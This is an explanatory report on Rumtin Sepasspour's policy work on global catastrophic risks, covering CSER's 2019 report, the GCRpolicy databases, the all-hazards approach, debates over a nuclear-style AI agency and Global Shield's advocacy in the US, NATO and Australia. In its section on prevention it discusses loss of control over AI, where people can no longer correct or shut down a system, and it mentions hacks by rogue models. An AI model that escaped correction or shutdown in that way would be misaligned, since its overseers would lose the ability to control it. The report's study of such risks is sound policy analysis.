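# Rumtin Sepasspour on global catastrophic risk policy, including AI

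## Background and the first policy options for governments, 2019 to 2022

Rumtin Sepasspour is a policy researcher and former Australian government official. He studies what national governments should do about global catastrophes, such as nuclear war, severe pandemics, ecosystem collapse and disasters involving artificial intelligence.

Rumtin Sepasspour came to global catastrophic risk policy from government. According to his biography at The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public, he left the private sector for the Australian Public Service. He worked as an analyst at the Department of Defence, and on foreign policy and national security at the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet. His profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge institute that studies threats to human survival, adds that the Defence job was in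 intelligence. He became a research affiliate of CSER and a visiting fellow at the Australian National University. With money from the philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund, he led a project to build up the field's research community. He later co-founded the advocacy organisation Global Shield.

He also sat on the board of the Commission for the Human Future. The Australian National University's *Ten threats to humanity's survival identified in Australian report calling for action* describes the commission as an organisation of researchers and citizens that grew out of a workshop on existential risks. In 2020 it published a list of ten threats and argued that countries must solve them together, "in ways that make none of them worse". The Conversation's *There are 10 catastrophic threats facing humans right now* notes that the list was in no order of priority. Sepasspour likewise went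 on to argue for treating the hazards together (the "all-hazards approach" of 2023), and his first large project was also a long list that its readers wanted someone to rank.

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that severely harms people across the world. Ord, Mercer and colleagues (2021) write in *Future Proof*, a set of recommendations to the British government, that many research papers have in mind a rough threshold of 10% or more of humanity dying. In a population of about 8 billion, that is some 800 million deaths, many times the toll of Covid-19. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's prospects. Survivors of a global catastrophe could rebuild, but an existential catastrophe by definition rules out recovery, so it can have no precedent in human history. Ord and colleagues use "extreme risks" for the two together.

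A national risk assessment is a government's regular ranking of the dangers its country faces by likelihood and impact. The method suits floods and storms because officials can count past cases, which they can't do for human extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in six chance of existential catastrophe in the next hundred years was a considered judgement, and officials who have to rate the risk of an AI disaster must also rely on judgement.

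### Why governments neglect catastrophic risk

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) took up this problem in *Managing global catastrophic risks, Part 1: Understand*, which the University of Cambridge announced in August 2019. CSER planned it as the first of a series for national policy-makers, with later parts on how to mitigate the risks, prepare for them, respond to them and communicate about them. The university's announcement and CSER's summary both credit the centre's researchers as a group, without naming any of them. Sepasspour may well have contributed to it, because the Phys.org version of the announcement, *Governments need to take urgent action against global catastrophic risks* (2019), refers readers to the website of GCRpolicy, a project he ran. This does not prove authorship, so the arguments below are attributed to CSER.

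The centre lists five kinds of danger, all of them partly or wholly of human making:

- tipping points in the environment, from climate change or mass loss of biodiversity;
- malicious or accidentally harmful use of AI;
- malicious use of advanced biotechnologies, or their unintended consequences;
- a natural or engineered pandemic;
- use of nuclear weapons, whether by intention, miscalculation, accident or terrorism.

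CSER grants that the likelihood of a global catastrophe in the next 20 years is uncertain. It argues that governments should still act, because the worst cases include mass harm and the collapse of societies, and governments have a responsibility to protect their citizens from harm on that scale.

This argument is persuasive, but it leaves open how much a government should spend. For example, a disaster might kill a tenth of a country's 26 million people. If the chance of it happening is one in a thousand each year, the expected toll is 2,600 deaths a year, around twice the number who die on Australia's roads. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected toll is 260, and a treasury official could reasonably put road safety first. Severity alone is enough to put a risk on the agenda, but its priority still depends on its probability, which nobody knows.

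CSER gives two kinds of reasons for the neglect, one of them political. Leaders focus on the short term, either by inclination or because their position forces them to, and political systems offer them little reward for work on distant or emerging problems. This focus is strongest where vested interests oppose action or the trade-offs are painful. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2019) that November said more bluntly that governments have never managed to turn much of their attention from present events to uncertain future ones.

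The other reason is that bureaucracies have one or more of four weaknesses, according to CSER, depending on the country and the issue. They adapt slowly to new issues, manage risk badly in both their habits and their procedures, lack technical expertise, or suffer from failure of imagination, meaning that officials do not seriously consider events unlike those they have lived through. All four weaknesses affect how governments handle AI. The technology changes quickly, most of the people who understand it work outside government, and an AI catastrophe has never happened.

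CSER's summary does not mention another reason that an economist would probably put near the top. If one country pays to prevent a global catastrophe, every other country benefits, so each has a motive to wait for someone else to pay. Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal and a co-founder of CSER, partly addressed this in the university's announcement. He said that global problems need global solutions, but that countries must also act individually, and those that move first will set an example. Setting an example is a weak remedy for free-riding, though it works better for preparation than for prevention, since food reserves or a hardened electricity grid mainly protect the country that pays for them.

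### Five groups of measures

CSER concedes that some political systems may need structural reform before they take future generations seriously. It does not want officials to wait for that. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, backed the report on the same ground, saying that governments have no time to wait for such reform and do not need it in order to begin. The report then offers 59 options for understanding the risks better, in five groups:

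- **Risk management practice.** Governments would get better at finding and tracking dangers to the national interest, from foreign as well as domestic sources. National risk assessment is the main tool.
- **Decision-making on futures and risk.** Laws and policies would oblige or help officials to act on what the analysts find.
- **A holistic view of extreme risks.** Officials would study these risks as a whole, in enough depth to choose between ways of mitigating them, preparing for them and responding to them.
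- **Futures analysis.** Methods such as horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, would alert policy-makers to new issues and support longer-term policy.
- **Science and research capability.** Governments would build up technical expertise, so that they understand both the problem and the possible solutions.

Each of these headings covers multiple hazards, and AI is treated the same way as a pandemic or a nuclear exchange. The last group probably matters most for AI, because a ministry without technical staff has to rely on a developer's claims about what a system can do.

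The five groups of options address the bureaucratic problems CSER identified much better than the political ones. Futures analysis helps with failure of imagination, and hiring scientists supplies missing expertise, but neither gives a minister a reason to care about a disaster that will probably not happen before the next election. CSER wrote for "forward-leaning leaders and senior officials", who already want to act but lack a method. The options are useful to them, but will go unused in governments without such people, which should be most governments by CSER's own account of political incentives.

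Catherine Rhodes, then CSER's executive director, said at the launch that the UK was ahead of its peers in national risk assessment, foresight and contact with academics, but that even the UK needed new approaches. Covid-19 reached the country less than six months later. It killed tens of thousands of people in Britain and, on the estimate that Ord and colleagues use, cost more than £300 billion in 2020 alone. The British case shows that a government can lead its peers at identifying risks, the subject of the first part of CSER's series, and still be badly exposed when one of them arrives. One case cannot show that good assessment is useless, since a country without it might have done worse.

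### GCRpolicy and its database of ideas

Sepasspour tried to move this work from understanding to action through a project called GCRpolicy (Global Catastrophic Risk Policy). P2P Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risk Policy* reproduces the project's mission statement, which shares whole sentences with CSER's summary of the 2019 report. The statement's goal is for major governments to have measures in place by 2030 to understand, prevent, prepare for and respond to global catastrophic risks.

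The project's main product was Global Catastrophic Risk Policy's *Policy ideas database* (2022), a collection of recommendations from researchers who study existential risk. Those recommendations were scattered across papers and reports, and officials had no quick way to survey them. One reader counted 257 policy ideas at the release, with more to come. A companion database covered the research itself, and the same reader counted 338 articles and reports, all from 2016 or later.

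There is good but indirect evidence that Sepasspour ran both the policy database and its companion research database. Readers of *Release of existential risk research database*, the forum post that launched the research database, thank its author as "Rumtin", and he replies that he wants to promote updates to both databases. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk set up an expert group to connect scientists with policy-makers, and its report on the group says that one of the members created the policy database. Others who worked with the project refer to a GCR Policy "team", so he had help.

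Those others were mainly at Rethink Priorities, a think tank where Abi Olvera built a sister database for AI policy alone. Between mid-2022 and early 2023 she gathered 443 ideas, mostly with the United States in mind. They came from public reports, private documents and correspondence as well as from GCRpolicy. Rethink Priorities does not break the total down by source, but it ranks the exchange with GCRpolicy as one of the two largest. The two projects copied ideas from each other, which left some duplicates.

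GCRpolicy kept a public list of policy ideas and a longer non-public one. An AI idea from Olvera's collection could join the public list only if it came from a published report, scored high on impact and confidence, and scored medium to high on feasibility and specificity. Other ideas went to the non-public list, which the team shared on request. Rethink Priorities' *Submit an Idea to AIPolicyIdeas.com* estimated that list's audience at about 20 people.

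A list of 257 ideas does not tell a government what to do first, so it is of little help to a minister with money and parliamentary time for only three. One early reader proposed that experts rank the ideas within each category by likely impact, feasibility and how much attention they already get, and note who is best placed to push for each.

GCRpolicy did have a scoring scheme, so the objection is not quite fair, but the scores were not very reliable. Rethink Priorities, which adapted the scheme for its own five-point scale from "very low" to "very high", warns that people assigned most of the ratings in its database quickly, without expertise or careful analysis. The two teams also defined "confidence" differently. If a rater was certain that a proposal would achieve almost nothing, Rethink Priorities would record low impact and high confidence, because the rater was sure of the rating.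 GCRpolicy's written rule defined confidence as confidence that the idea is good, so the same proposal should have scored low on both. In practice, GCRpolicy's raters gave some low-impact ideas high confidence anyway. Sorting a merged list by confidence would therefore have mixed ideas that raters were sure would work with ideas they were sure would achieve little.

Unlike Olvera's database, GCRpolicy's scheme included in its feasibility criteria whether another country could adopt the idea, a sensible criterion for a list meant for governments everywhere. Olvera's database also had no column for the harm a policy might do, and Rethink Priorities admits that some of the database's entries may have negative expected impact.

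Even a better scoring scheme would have been limited by the research behind the ideas. A reader looking for studies for the Unjournal, a project that organises public evaluations of research, asked Sepasspour which entries in the companion database made testable empirical claims. Sepasspour answered from memory that few of the publications were highly quantitative or mathematical, and said the database was too simple for this purpose. He had sorted it by type of risk and relevance to policy, which were what he needed. From a quick skim, the reader had the impression that the papers were broad and supported many claims at once with anecdotes and case studies. If so, an expert panel could have ranked the 257 ideas, but mostly on its own judgement.

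### *Future Proof*, a costed plan for one country

Sepasspour sometimes gets the credit for *Future Proof*, published in June 2021. It is not his. CSER's page for the report lists eleven authors without him, and Ord and colleagues do not name him among the section contributors or the people they thank. The comparison is useful all the same, because they wrote for a single government, gave it twelve months and priced many of their proposals:

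- £600,000 a year for better foresight and for tracking progress in AI research;
- £1.5 million a year to bring technical AI experts into government;
- £8.3 million a year for better assessment of extreme risks, a Chief Risk Officer and the "three lines of defence" model, in which those who run an activity own its risks, a separate team oversees them and independent auditors check both;
- £35 million a year for free computing power for AI safety research and other socially beneficial work.

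The annual costs in Ord and colleagues' summary table total about £53 million, two thirds of it for computing. They give no cost for some measures, such as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Ord and colleagues are more explicit about AI than CSER was in 2019. They name a human-level AI that does not share human objectives as an extreme risk in itself, while CSER wrote of harmful "use", which suggests that a person is directing the AI.

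## The all-hazards approach and the global governance of AI, 2023

Governments usually assign each catastrophic risk to a different department. In 2023 Sepasspour argued that this wastes money and effort, first in a report for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a US research organisation, and then on 24 November in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on man-made threats to humanity. He proposed an all-hazards approach, in which policy addresses several catastrophic risks at once through their shared causes, effects and remedies. Emergency managers had long used the phrase for plans that cover floods, fires and explosions.

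### Shared drivers and shared obstacles

In *A new “all-hazards” approach for reducing multiple catastrophic threats*, Sepasspour (2023) traces nuclear weapons, climate change, pandemics, advanced technologies and space weather to common drivers such as geopolitical competition, economic growth and technological advancement.

Competition between great powers gives them a reason to keep nuclear arsenals and hurry AI development, and makes them slower to share outbreak data or agree on emissions cuts. Economic growth raises energy use and funds both air travel, which spreads disease, and the data centres used to train AI models. New technology can make a pathogen easier to engineer.

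Space weather fits this scheme less well, because nothing people do affects the Sun. Disaster researchers address this by splitting a risk into the hazard itself, the people and things exposed to it, their vulnerability and their capacity to respond. A solar storm that would have done little harm in 1800 could be a disaster now, because growth and technology have made rich countries dependent on electricity. These drivers have increased vulnerability without changing the hazard.

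Identifying a shared cause helps only if a government is able and willing to act on it. Hardly any government will give up economic growth or new technology to reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and most want more of both. A government could steer growth and technology, for example by funding safer technologies first, but that soon requires decisions about particular technologies. Geopolitical competition is a better target, since an agreement that eases tension between two nuclear powers could also help them cooperate on AI. However, small and middle-sized countries can do less about it than about the other causes.

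*Hazards with escalation potential*, a study from the same period, looked at what the worst hazards do instead of what causes them. UNDRR, the UN's disaster risk office, produced it with CSER and others, drawing on published research, an expert survey and consultations. The study found that hazards capable of escalating into global catastrophe can affect multiple systems and bypass a society's established ways of responding. This may be more practical for officials than a list of drivers, because a planner can't do much about technological progress in general but can check whether a hospital, a bank and a water company would all fail together.

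Sepasspour then argues that the terrain for tackling the threats is also similar, with "shared challenges and features". None of the obstacles in CSER's *Managing global catastrophic risks*, from weak political incentives to failure of imagination, is specific to a single hazard. If ministers get no credit for preventing a pandemic, they will get none for preventing an AI disaster either. A reform that changed the incentive, such as a legal duty to report to parliament on catastrophic risks, would help with both.

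### What single-risk policy misses

GCRI's *All-Hazards Policy for Global Catastrophic Risk* summarises the case for the report: the risks are similar and linked in many ways, measures against them can reinforce each other, and policy that addresses one risk at a time fails to take advantage of this.

An example with invented figures shows how assessing hazards separately can miss the synergies. Suppose that emergency generators and food stores cost $30 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of losses in any blackout lasting weeks, and that a solar storm and a cyberattack each have a 1% chance per year of causing one. The space weather agency calculates an expected benefit of $20 million a year (1% of $2 billion) and rejects the programme because it costs more than that. The cybersecurity agency does the same. The combined benefit is about $40 million a year, so the country has rejected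 a programme worth more than it costs.

In general, the yearly value of a measure is the sum of *p* × *s* over all the hazards it helps with, where *p* is the chance that a hazard strikes in a year and *s* is the loss the measure would then avoid. Policymakers who consider only one risk count only one term of this sum, so they undervalue measures that help a little against many hazards more than those that help a lot against one.

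Linkages are harder to quantify. Global Governance Forum's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* gives the example of AI-enabled cyber capabilities interacting with old nuclear command-and-control systems, which raises the risk of miscalculation or unintended escalation. An office that studies AI might treat this as a hacking problem and a defence ministry might treat it as a problem of ageing equipment, so neither would necessarily see how a software flaw could lead to a nuclear exchange.

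GCRpolicy's mission statement gave governments four tasks, and other researchers' proposals show what shared measures could look like under each.

- **Understand.** Governments could put global hazards into their national risk assessments. The New Zealand researcher Matt Boyd complains that such assessments concentrate on familiar local natural hazards and leave out nuclear war, very large volcanic eruptions and engineered pandemics.
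- **Prevent.** Rhodes and Kemp (2024) want governments to identify instruments that address multiple risks and drivers, and to fund research on how drivers and hazards are related.
- **Prepare.** Boyd recommends "generalised resilience", meaning that a country secures basic needs such as food and energy whatever the cause of the disruption.
- **Respond.** Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which countries would rapidly step up action once they saw early warning signs of catastrophic change.

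Preparation is the easiest of the four to share between hazards, because people need water and food in every disaster. Prevention is the hardest, because a treaty on warheads, for example, does nothing to stop a virus or restrain an AI developer.

### An illustration: two ways to lose electricity for weeks

Suppose, in an example that does not come from Sepasspour, that a country loses most of its electricity for several weeks. In one version, attackers use AI to find flaws in the software that controls the grid and shut the grid down. *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists briefing for US policymakers, lists "scalable offensive cyber operations" among the existing risks that more capable AI makes worse. In the other version, an eruption on the Sun disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and the resulting currents in long power lines damage transformers.

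Solar storms and cyberattacks have both caused blackouts on a smaller scale. A solar storm in March 1989 blacked out Quebec for about nine hours, and in December 2015 hackers cut power to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine for up to six hours. A blackout of several weeks would probably need physical damage to large equipment, or attackers who kept regaining access to the grid's systems.

| Measure | AI-enabled cyberattack | Solar storm |
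|---|---|---|
| Backup power for hospitals and water pumps | Helps | Helps |
| Stores of food, water and medicine | Helps | Helps |
| Communications that work without the grid | Helps | Helps, if they survive the storm |
| An agreed chain of command | Helps | Helps |
| Controls on AI models | May prevent the attack | No effect |
| Space-weather forecasts | No effect | Give operators time to protect the grid |

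Four of the six measures serve both disasters, and those four would determine how many people die in the third week. This supports the all-hazards approach, because a country can justify buying these measures without knowing which disaster is coming or having a reliable estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled attack.

The shared measures still need people who know the particular hazards. A solar storm can disrupt satellites and long-range radio, so an emergency network built on either might fail when it is needed. Generators survive a storm well, but attackers might disable any that connect to the same network as the grid. The chain of command also faces different decisions. A storm passes within days, but attackers may strike again during repairs, and someone has to decide whether to retaliate.

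Space-weather forecasts and controls on AI models each do something that the four shared measures can't. A forecast can give grid operators hours or even days to reduce the load on vulnerable transformers. Controls on AI models, such as tests for hacking ability before release and limits on who may use the strongest systems, could prevent the cyberattack. No government can prevent a solar storm, so protection against one has to come mostly from resilience. If the AI controls worked, a government that spent everything on generators to prepare for the cyberattack would have neglected the cheaper remedy.

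### The objection from prevention

Loss of control over AI, in which people can no longer correct a powerful system or shut it down, is the hardest case for the all-hazards approach. Many who worry about it think it could end in human extinction. If it did, *s* in the calculation above would be zero, because food stores and generators would prevent no losses. However likely the hazard is, only lowering its probability, *p*, would then help.

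Miotti (2023), in *Taking control*, describes three measures that a policy of prevention might include. The first is a global cap on the computing power used to train any single AI system, since more computing power tends to produce a more capable system. The second would require developers to show, before critical experiments, that the risks are below an acceptable level. The third is an internationally governed institution for safety research and oversight of advanced AI, with a "kill switch" to halt development or withdraw models in an emergency. The policy does not include stocks of food and fuel, and although the kill switch is a response measure, it would be of no use in a pandemic.

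GCRI's summary of the all-hazards report contains no reply to this objection, but Sepasspour's other work suggests two replies. First, GCRpolicy's mission includes prevention as well as preparation and response, so he never asked governments only to prepare for the consequences. Second, his emphasis on drivers is also a theory of prevention, because if rivalry between states makes developers hurry, easing that rivalry should reduce the danger.

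The second reply is weaker than it looks because companies also compete with each other for customers and investors, and would do so even if the US and China were on excellent terms. Diplomacy is also slow, while a rule on testing could apply to the next model.

However, the objection covers only part of the danger from AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study with 272 international experts, ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the most important AI risks. The panel gave 18 of 24 risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Its example of a catastrophe was over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a million deaths is about 1/800 of the 10%-of-humanity threshold. Nearly everyone would survive an event of that size and would need power and food. Yet the panel placed most of the responsibility on AI developers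 and those who govern them, and its remedies include regulation, liability and mandatory insurance. A government that takes these estimates seriously needs both shared preparations and hazard-specific policy, but for loss of control it needs hazard-specific policy far more.

### The objection from responsibility

A department that manages one hazard knows when it has failed, but if a government spreads the duty over all hazards and all departments, each department can assume that another is doing the work. Their focus can also drift towards hazards that are familiar or politically urgent. The United States placed its Federal Emergency Management Agency, which worked on all hazards, inside the new Department of Homeland Security after the terrorist attacks of September 2001. When the agency handled Hurricane Katrina badly in 2005, many critics blamed the new department's focus on terrorism.

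Sepasspour returned to the subject in August 2024 in an article with Courtney Tee, under the headline that global threats should not be "managed separately". The newsletter of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) quotes their defence of "the slow, and at times boring work of risk governance". Risk governance means deciding who assesses a risk, who acts on the assessment and who checks the result, but Sepasspour and Tee don't say in the quoted passage who should be responsible.

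Governments can make someone responsible for overall risk. Ord and colleagues wanted Britain to have a Chief Risk Officer, and the US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, as RAND (2024) describes it, requires two officials to coordinate an assessment of the risks. The best arrangement is probably a central office responsible for the overall assessment and the shared measures, with a named department for each hazard. The office would need some control over money, so that it could buy equipment such as generators when it found that nobody else had.

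### Sepasspour's doubts about a nuclear-style agency for AI

While he was stressing what the hazards have in common, Sepasspour also argued that AI differs too much from nuclear weapons for governments to copy nuclear institutions. These positions are compatible, because hazards can share drivers and consequences and still need different prevention tools. But his doubts about the nuclear model strengthen the case for hazard-specific policy on AI.

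Proposals for global AI bodies were multiplying in 2023. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* sorts them into seven models, ranging from building scientific consensus to enforcing restrictions and responding to emergencies. The heads of OpenAI favoured something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material from civilian use to weapons.

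Sepasspour contributed the article "A reality check and a way forward for the global governance of artificial intelligence" to the debate. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, Hatz (2025) counts him among the critics of nuclear-inspired proposals and attributes three objections to him. Hatz does not describe the article's "way forward".

One objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, and an inspector who finds highly enriched uranium has a good idea of what to worry about. The same AI model can help a hospital write software and help a criminal break into it, so an inspector can't learn much from finding it.

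Defenders of the nuclear model reply that inspectors could monitor the inputs instead. Hatz describes several proposals to treat advanced chips much as nuclear agreements treat fissile material. Chips are physical objects, and few companies can make the best ones. Monitoring them addresses much of the objection for the largest training runs, which need enormous numbers of chips. It works less well once a model exists, because anyone with a copy can run it on far less hardware.

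Sepasspour also pointed to the role of non-state developers. States ran the early nuclear weapons programmes, so a treaty between states bound the people who built the bombs. Private companies build most advanced AI. This makes an agreement more complicated but does not mean it would fail, since governments license private nuclear power stations and could license AI developers too.

His remaining objection, that AI develops quickly and unpredictably, is the strongest. The IAEA opened in 1957, twelve years after the first atomic bombs, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not signed until 1968. An AI agency that took as long would write its rules for systems no longer in use. *Every Country Is on Its Own on AI*, published in June 2023 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reached a similar view and called the hope of building such an institution in time "likely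 a pipe dream".

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ, because people can also learn from failures. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. According to one account in Hatz's review, it did so because the plan looked like an attempt to lock in American dominance, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once both superpowers were vulnerable to each other. This history is useful to anyone designing an AI agency, though it hardly makes one look more achievable.

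Others proposed spreading the work across several bodies. Carnegie Endowment (2024) expected a "regime complex" of institutions with different members, most of them existing bodies with wider mandates. Brookings likewise preferred a distributed network to consolidation in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. Such a network can start sooner than a single agency, but it may not include any body with the power to stop a dangerous training run, which Miotti's plan depends on.

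By late 2026 governments had not built a nuclear-style agency for AI. Chesterman and Hall (2026) were still calling for one in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that July, as UN meetings on AI opened in Geneva. The UN had set up a scientific panel on AI, but the panel does not write laws, according to Creatives Unite's *Why the world needs the UN to keep an eye on AI*. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, judged existing global mechanisms insufficient for the major risks.

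This record fits Sepasspour's scepticism, but it doesn't show that his reasons were the right ones. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported in *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (September 2026) that the United States had secured a G20 agreement on light-touch regulation of AI. A government that prefers light rules will not press for a strong inspectorate, whatever the technology is like, and none of the three objections that Hatz credits to Sepasspour concerns political will. The same briefing covers a proposed "AI Kill Switch Act", a response to hacks by rogue models. The proposal bears on Sepasspour's point about private developers, because lawmakers who cannot get a treaty can still try to regulate the companies in their own country.

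## Global Shield and the campaign for national law and policy, 2024 to 2026

The United States had a law on global catastrophic risk before Global Shield launched. Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act ("the 2022 Act") as part of the annual defence bill, which became law on 23 December 2022. Sepasspour's organisation therefore deserves no credit for the law, and its American work has mostly concerned what officials do with it. (Global Shield has no connection with the Global Shield against Climate Risks, a climate insurance scheme.)

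### What the 2022 Act requires

Title 6 of the U.S. Code defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation on a global scale. It sets no threshold, such as the death of 10% of humanity. It limits existential risk to human extinction, so a permanent loss of control over AI that left people alive would be a global catastrophic risk in American law but not an existential one.

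The law's examples of threats are severe pandemics, nuclear war, asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes, sudden and severe climate change, and emerging technologies, which include AI. The wording covers the "use and development" of a technology and both intentional and accidental harm, so it includes an accident in a developer's laboratory as well as a criminal's misuse of a finished model.

The Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) must coordinate the assessment and involve senior officials from across the government, including the National Security Adviser, the FBI, the Treasury and NASA. Their first report to Congress was due within a year of the Act, and another is due every ten years. PolicyRisk, a guide to the statute, lists what the report must contain: an estimate of cumulative risk over the next 30 years, an analysis of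 each threat, explanations in technical and plain language, the limits of the assessment, and proposals for improving it.

According to LegiList's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* (2022), the original bill would have required the President to add to each federal emergency plan a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe. The Department of Homeland Security would then have led an exercise to test the strategy. The enacted law has a section on a "catastrophic incident annex" to connect the assessment with emergency planning, and its definitions include the national exercise programme.

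Congress did change who runs the assessment. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill would have assigned it to a new interagency committee, which would also have reported on whether the government could keep functioning in a catastrophe. The enacted law instead relies on two officials who were already responsible for managing disasters. They can plan for the consequences of an AI catastrophe, but neither regulates AI developers.

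### RAND's assessment of six hazards

The department's science directorate and FEMA asked the Homeland Security Operational Analysis Center for help, according to the centre's *Evaluación global de riesgos catastróficos*, a repost of the assessment's abstract. The think tank RAND runs the centre for the government. RAND's *Assessing Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024) announced the result on 31 October 2024, ten months after the finished report was due to Congress.

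*Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) covers AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. It summarises existing knowledge about each hazard, including what makes a catastrophe more or less likely and how uncertain the evidence is. In a 12-page brief on the assessment, Espinosa, Lathrop and colleagues add that a hazard's consequences can lead to a variety of outcomes. A count of deaths would miss some of these, such as the collapse of a government whose citizens mostly survive.

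The assessment treats AI partly as an amplifier of other dangers, including nuclear war and pandemics, and partly as a threat to institutions and human control. Benjamin Boudreaux, a co-author, had described the second concern at a RAND event that March. He was less worried about a sudden disaster than about "a set of incremental harms that worsen over time", which he compared to climate change. If he is right, an emergency annex is a poor tool for much of the AI problem, because gradual harms may never lead anyone to declare an emergency.

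Willis and colleagues conclude that the hazards share some risk factors, such as the pace of technological change and weak international coordination, but that governments must tailor risk management to each hazard. This supports Sepasspour's case for assessing the risks together, but also the case for a separate policy on AI.

### An advocacy organisation with two main funders

Global Shield describes itself in Idealist's *Global Shield* as the first international advocacy organisation devoted to reducing global catastrophic risk. It has an office in Washington and adapts its advocacy to each country. Founders Pledge, a network of entrepreneurs who give to charity, reports in *Reducing global risks* that six of its members joined its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund in a $550,000 grant. The grant filled an urgent funding gap and let the existing team continue its work and launch the organisation.

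Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, recommended a further $2.32 million for Global Shield over two years, with the United States and Australia as the initial countries. It made the grants under its programmes on advanced AI and on pandemics. Global Shield's stated purpose covers every catastrophic hazard, but its largest known funder was mainly paying for progress on these two.

Global Shield Australia made the Australian submissions in its own name, and Sepasspour's colleague Jobe Solomon signed the organisation's main commentary on NATO. Sepasspour and Courtney Tee signed the August 2024 article on risk governance. Sepasspour co-founded the organisation and its proposals resemble his earlier work, but it would be wrong to quote the proposals as his personal views.

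### Washington, NATO and Canberra

In September 2024 Global Shield held a policy summit where members of Congress met people from FEMA, RAND and other organisations to discuss how to implement the 2022 Act. It also worked with Congress to require a new review of continuity plans, which set out how agencies keep operating when a disaster hits them. Founders Pledge calls the existing plans outdated and lists the review among Global Shield's achievements, but it is not a neutral judge because it paid to launch the organisation. The 2022 bill had also included a similar provision. Still, a legal requirement for a review is a more definite result than most advocacy groups achieve in their first years.

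The NATO campaign is about money that governments have already promised. In 2025 the allies agreed to invest up to 1.5% of GDP by 2035 in infrastructure, network security, civil preparedness, innovation and the defence industry. Solomon, listed as Director of NATO Policy in *Jobe Solomon*, his profile at the London defence think tank RUSI, wants enforceable standards for this spending. In *From Tehran to Brussels*, which RUSI published before the Ankara summit of July 2026, he warns of creative accounting. Some allies had counted military pensions towards an earlier spending pledge. Sweden has given Ukraine more than $10 billion in military aid and was considering whether to count such aid as resilience, which would use up the target without protecting power stations in Sweden.

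Solomon asks NATO to publish rules on what qualifies, reserve part of its innovation funds for resilience, and steer spending towards its seven baseline requirements for civil resilience. AI appears once in the commentary, as a technology that makes it easier for small groups to cause catastrophic harm. That July, associations representing Europe's electricity, water, telecoms and hospital sectors offered to help ensure that the spending delivers "meaningful new resilience capabilities". Eurelectric's *Joint Policy Statement European Critical Infrastructure Associations* (2026) lists Solomon as the contact, so Global Shield had at least recruited associations whose members would have to do the work.

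Most of the detail on AI comes from Australia, where the organisation concentrated on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, which requires owners of assets such as power grids and hospitals to manage the risks to them. Global Shield Australia argues in its *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025) that each owner sees only its own part of the system, and that only the national government can assess failures that spread from one sector to another. It proposes a legal duty on the Secretary of Home Affairs to publish a national assessment of such failures at least every three years, with a classified version for officials. A three-year interval suits AI much better than the ten-year interval in the American 2022 Act, under which the second report is due in December 2033.

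The group's model is Britain's National Risk Register, which compares 89 risks by likelihood and impact. Britain is an awkward example because Covid-19 hit it so badly. The Australian plan differs usefully in that owners would have to take account of the assessment in the risk programmes the law already requires.

By February 2026 the Department of Home Affairs had proposed stronger rules for those programmes. Global Shield Australia welcomed the proposed rules in its *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Proposed Enhancements* (2026). The group had been asking for changes in the same area, but that does not prove it caused the proposal.

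### What the organisation proposes on AI

Global Shield Australia's *Submission to the Department of Home Affairs' Consultation on Horizon 2* (2025) lists developments that government should watch, including models that help find and exploit unknown software flaws, AI agents that act with little supervision, and the spread of AI into energy, health care, transport and finance. The group also worries that safety testing is falling behind capabilities, and that a few foreign companies make all the best models. If a bank, a hospital and a grid operator all rely on the same model, one fault could stop all three. The group cites the precedent of the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, when one faulty update disabled about 8.5 million Windows computers.

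Home Affairs would be mainly responsible. Its Cyber and Infrastructure Security Centre would add catastrophic scenarios, including failures of AI across whole systems, to its annual review of risks. It would also tell infrastructure owners how to manage the AI they use, with worked examples for each sector. The government would assess and plan for catastrophic AI incidents. It would also follow research into making AI systems provably safe, and fund it where appropriate.

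Australia already has strong emergency powers. They apply when an incident has hit or is likely to hit critical infrastructure and could seriously damage the country's stability, defence or security. The Minister for Home Affairs can then demand information and give companies binding orders. In a serious cyberattack, the minister can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency, to intervene directly if the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister agree. Reforms in 2024 extended some of these powers from cyberattacks to all hazards.

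Global Shield Australia is concerned that nobody has tested these powers. Banks have asked whom they would deal with in a crisis and in what order, and water companies want to know what would trigger an intervention. The group wants a written framework that covers the warning signs, who decides, how the powers fit with those of the states and other regulators, what companies can expect in compensation, and how an intervention ends. Regular exercises with industry would then expose the gaps, and neither the framework nor the exercises would need new legislation.

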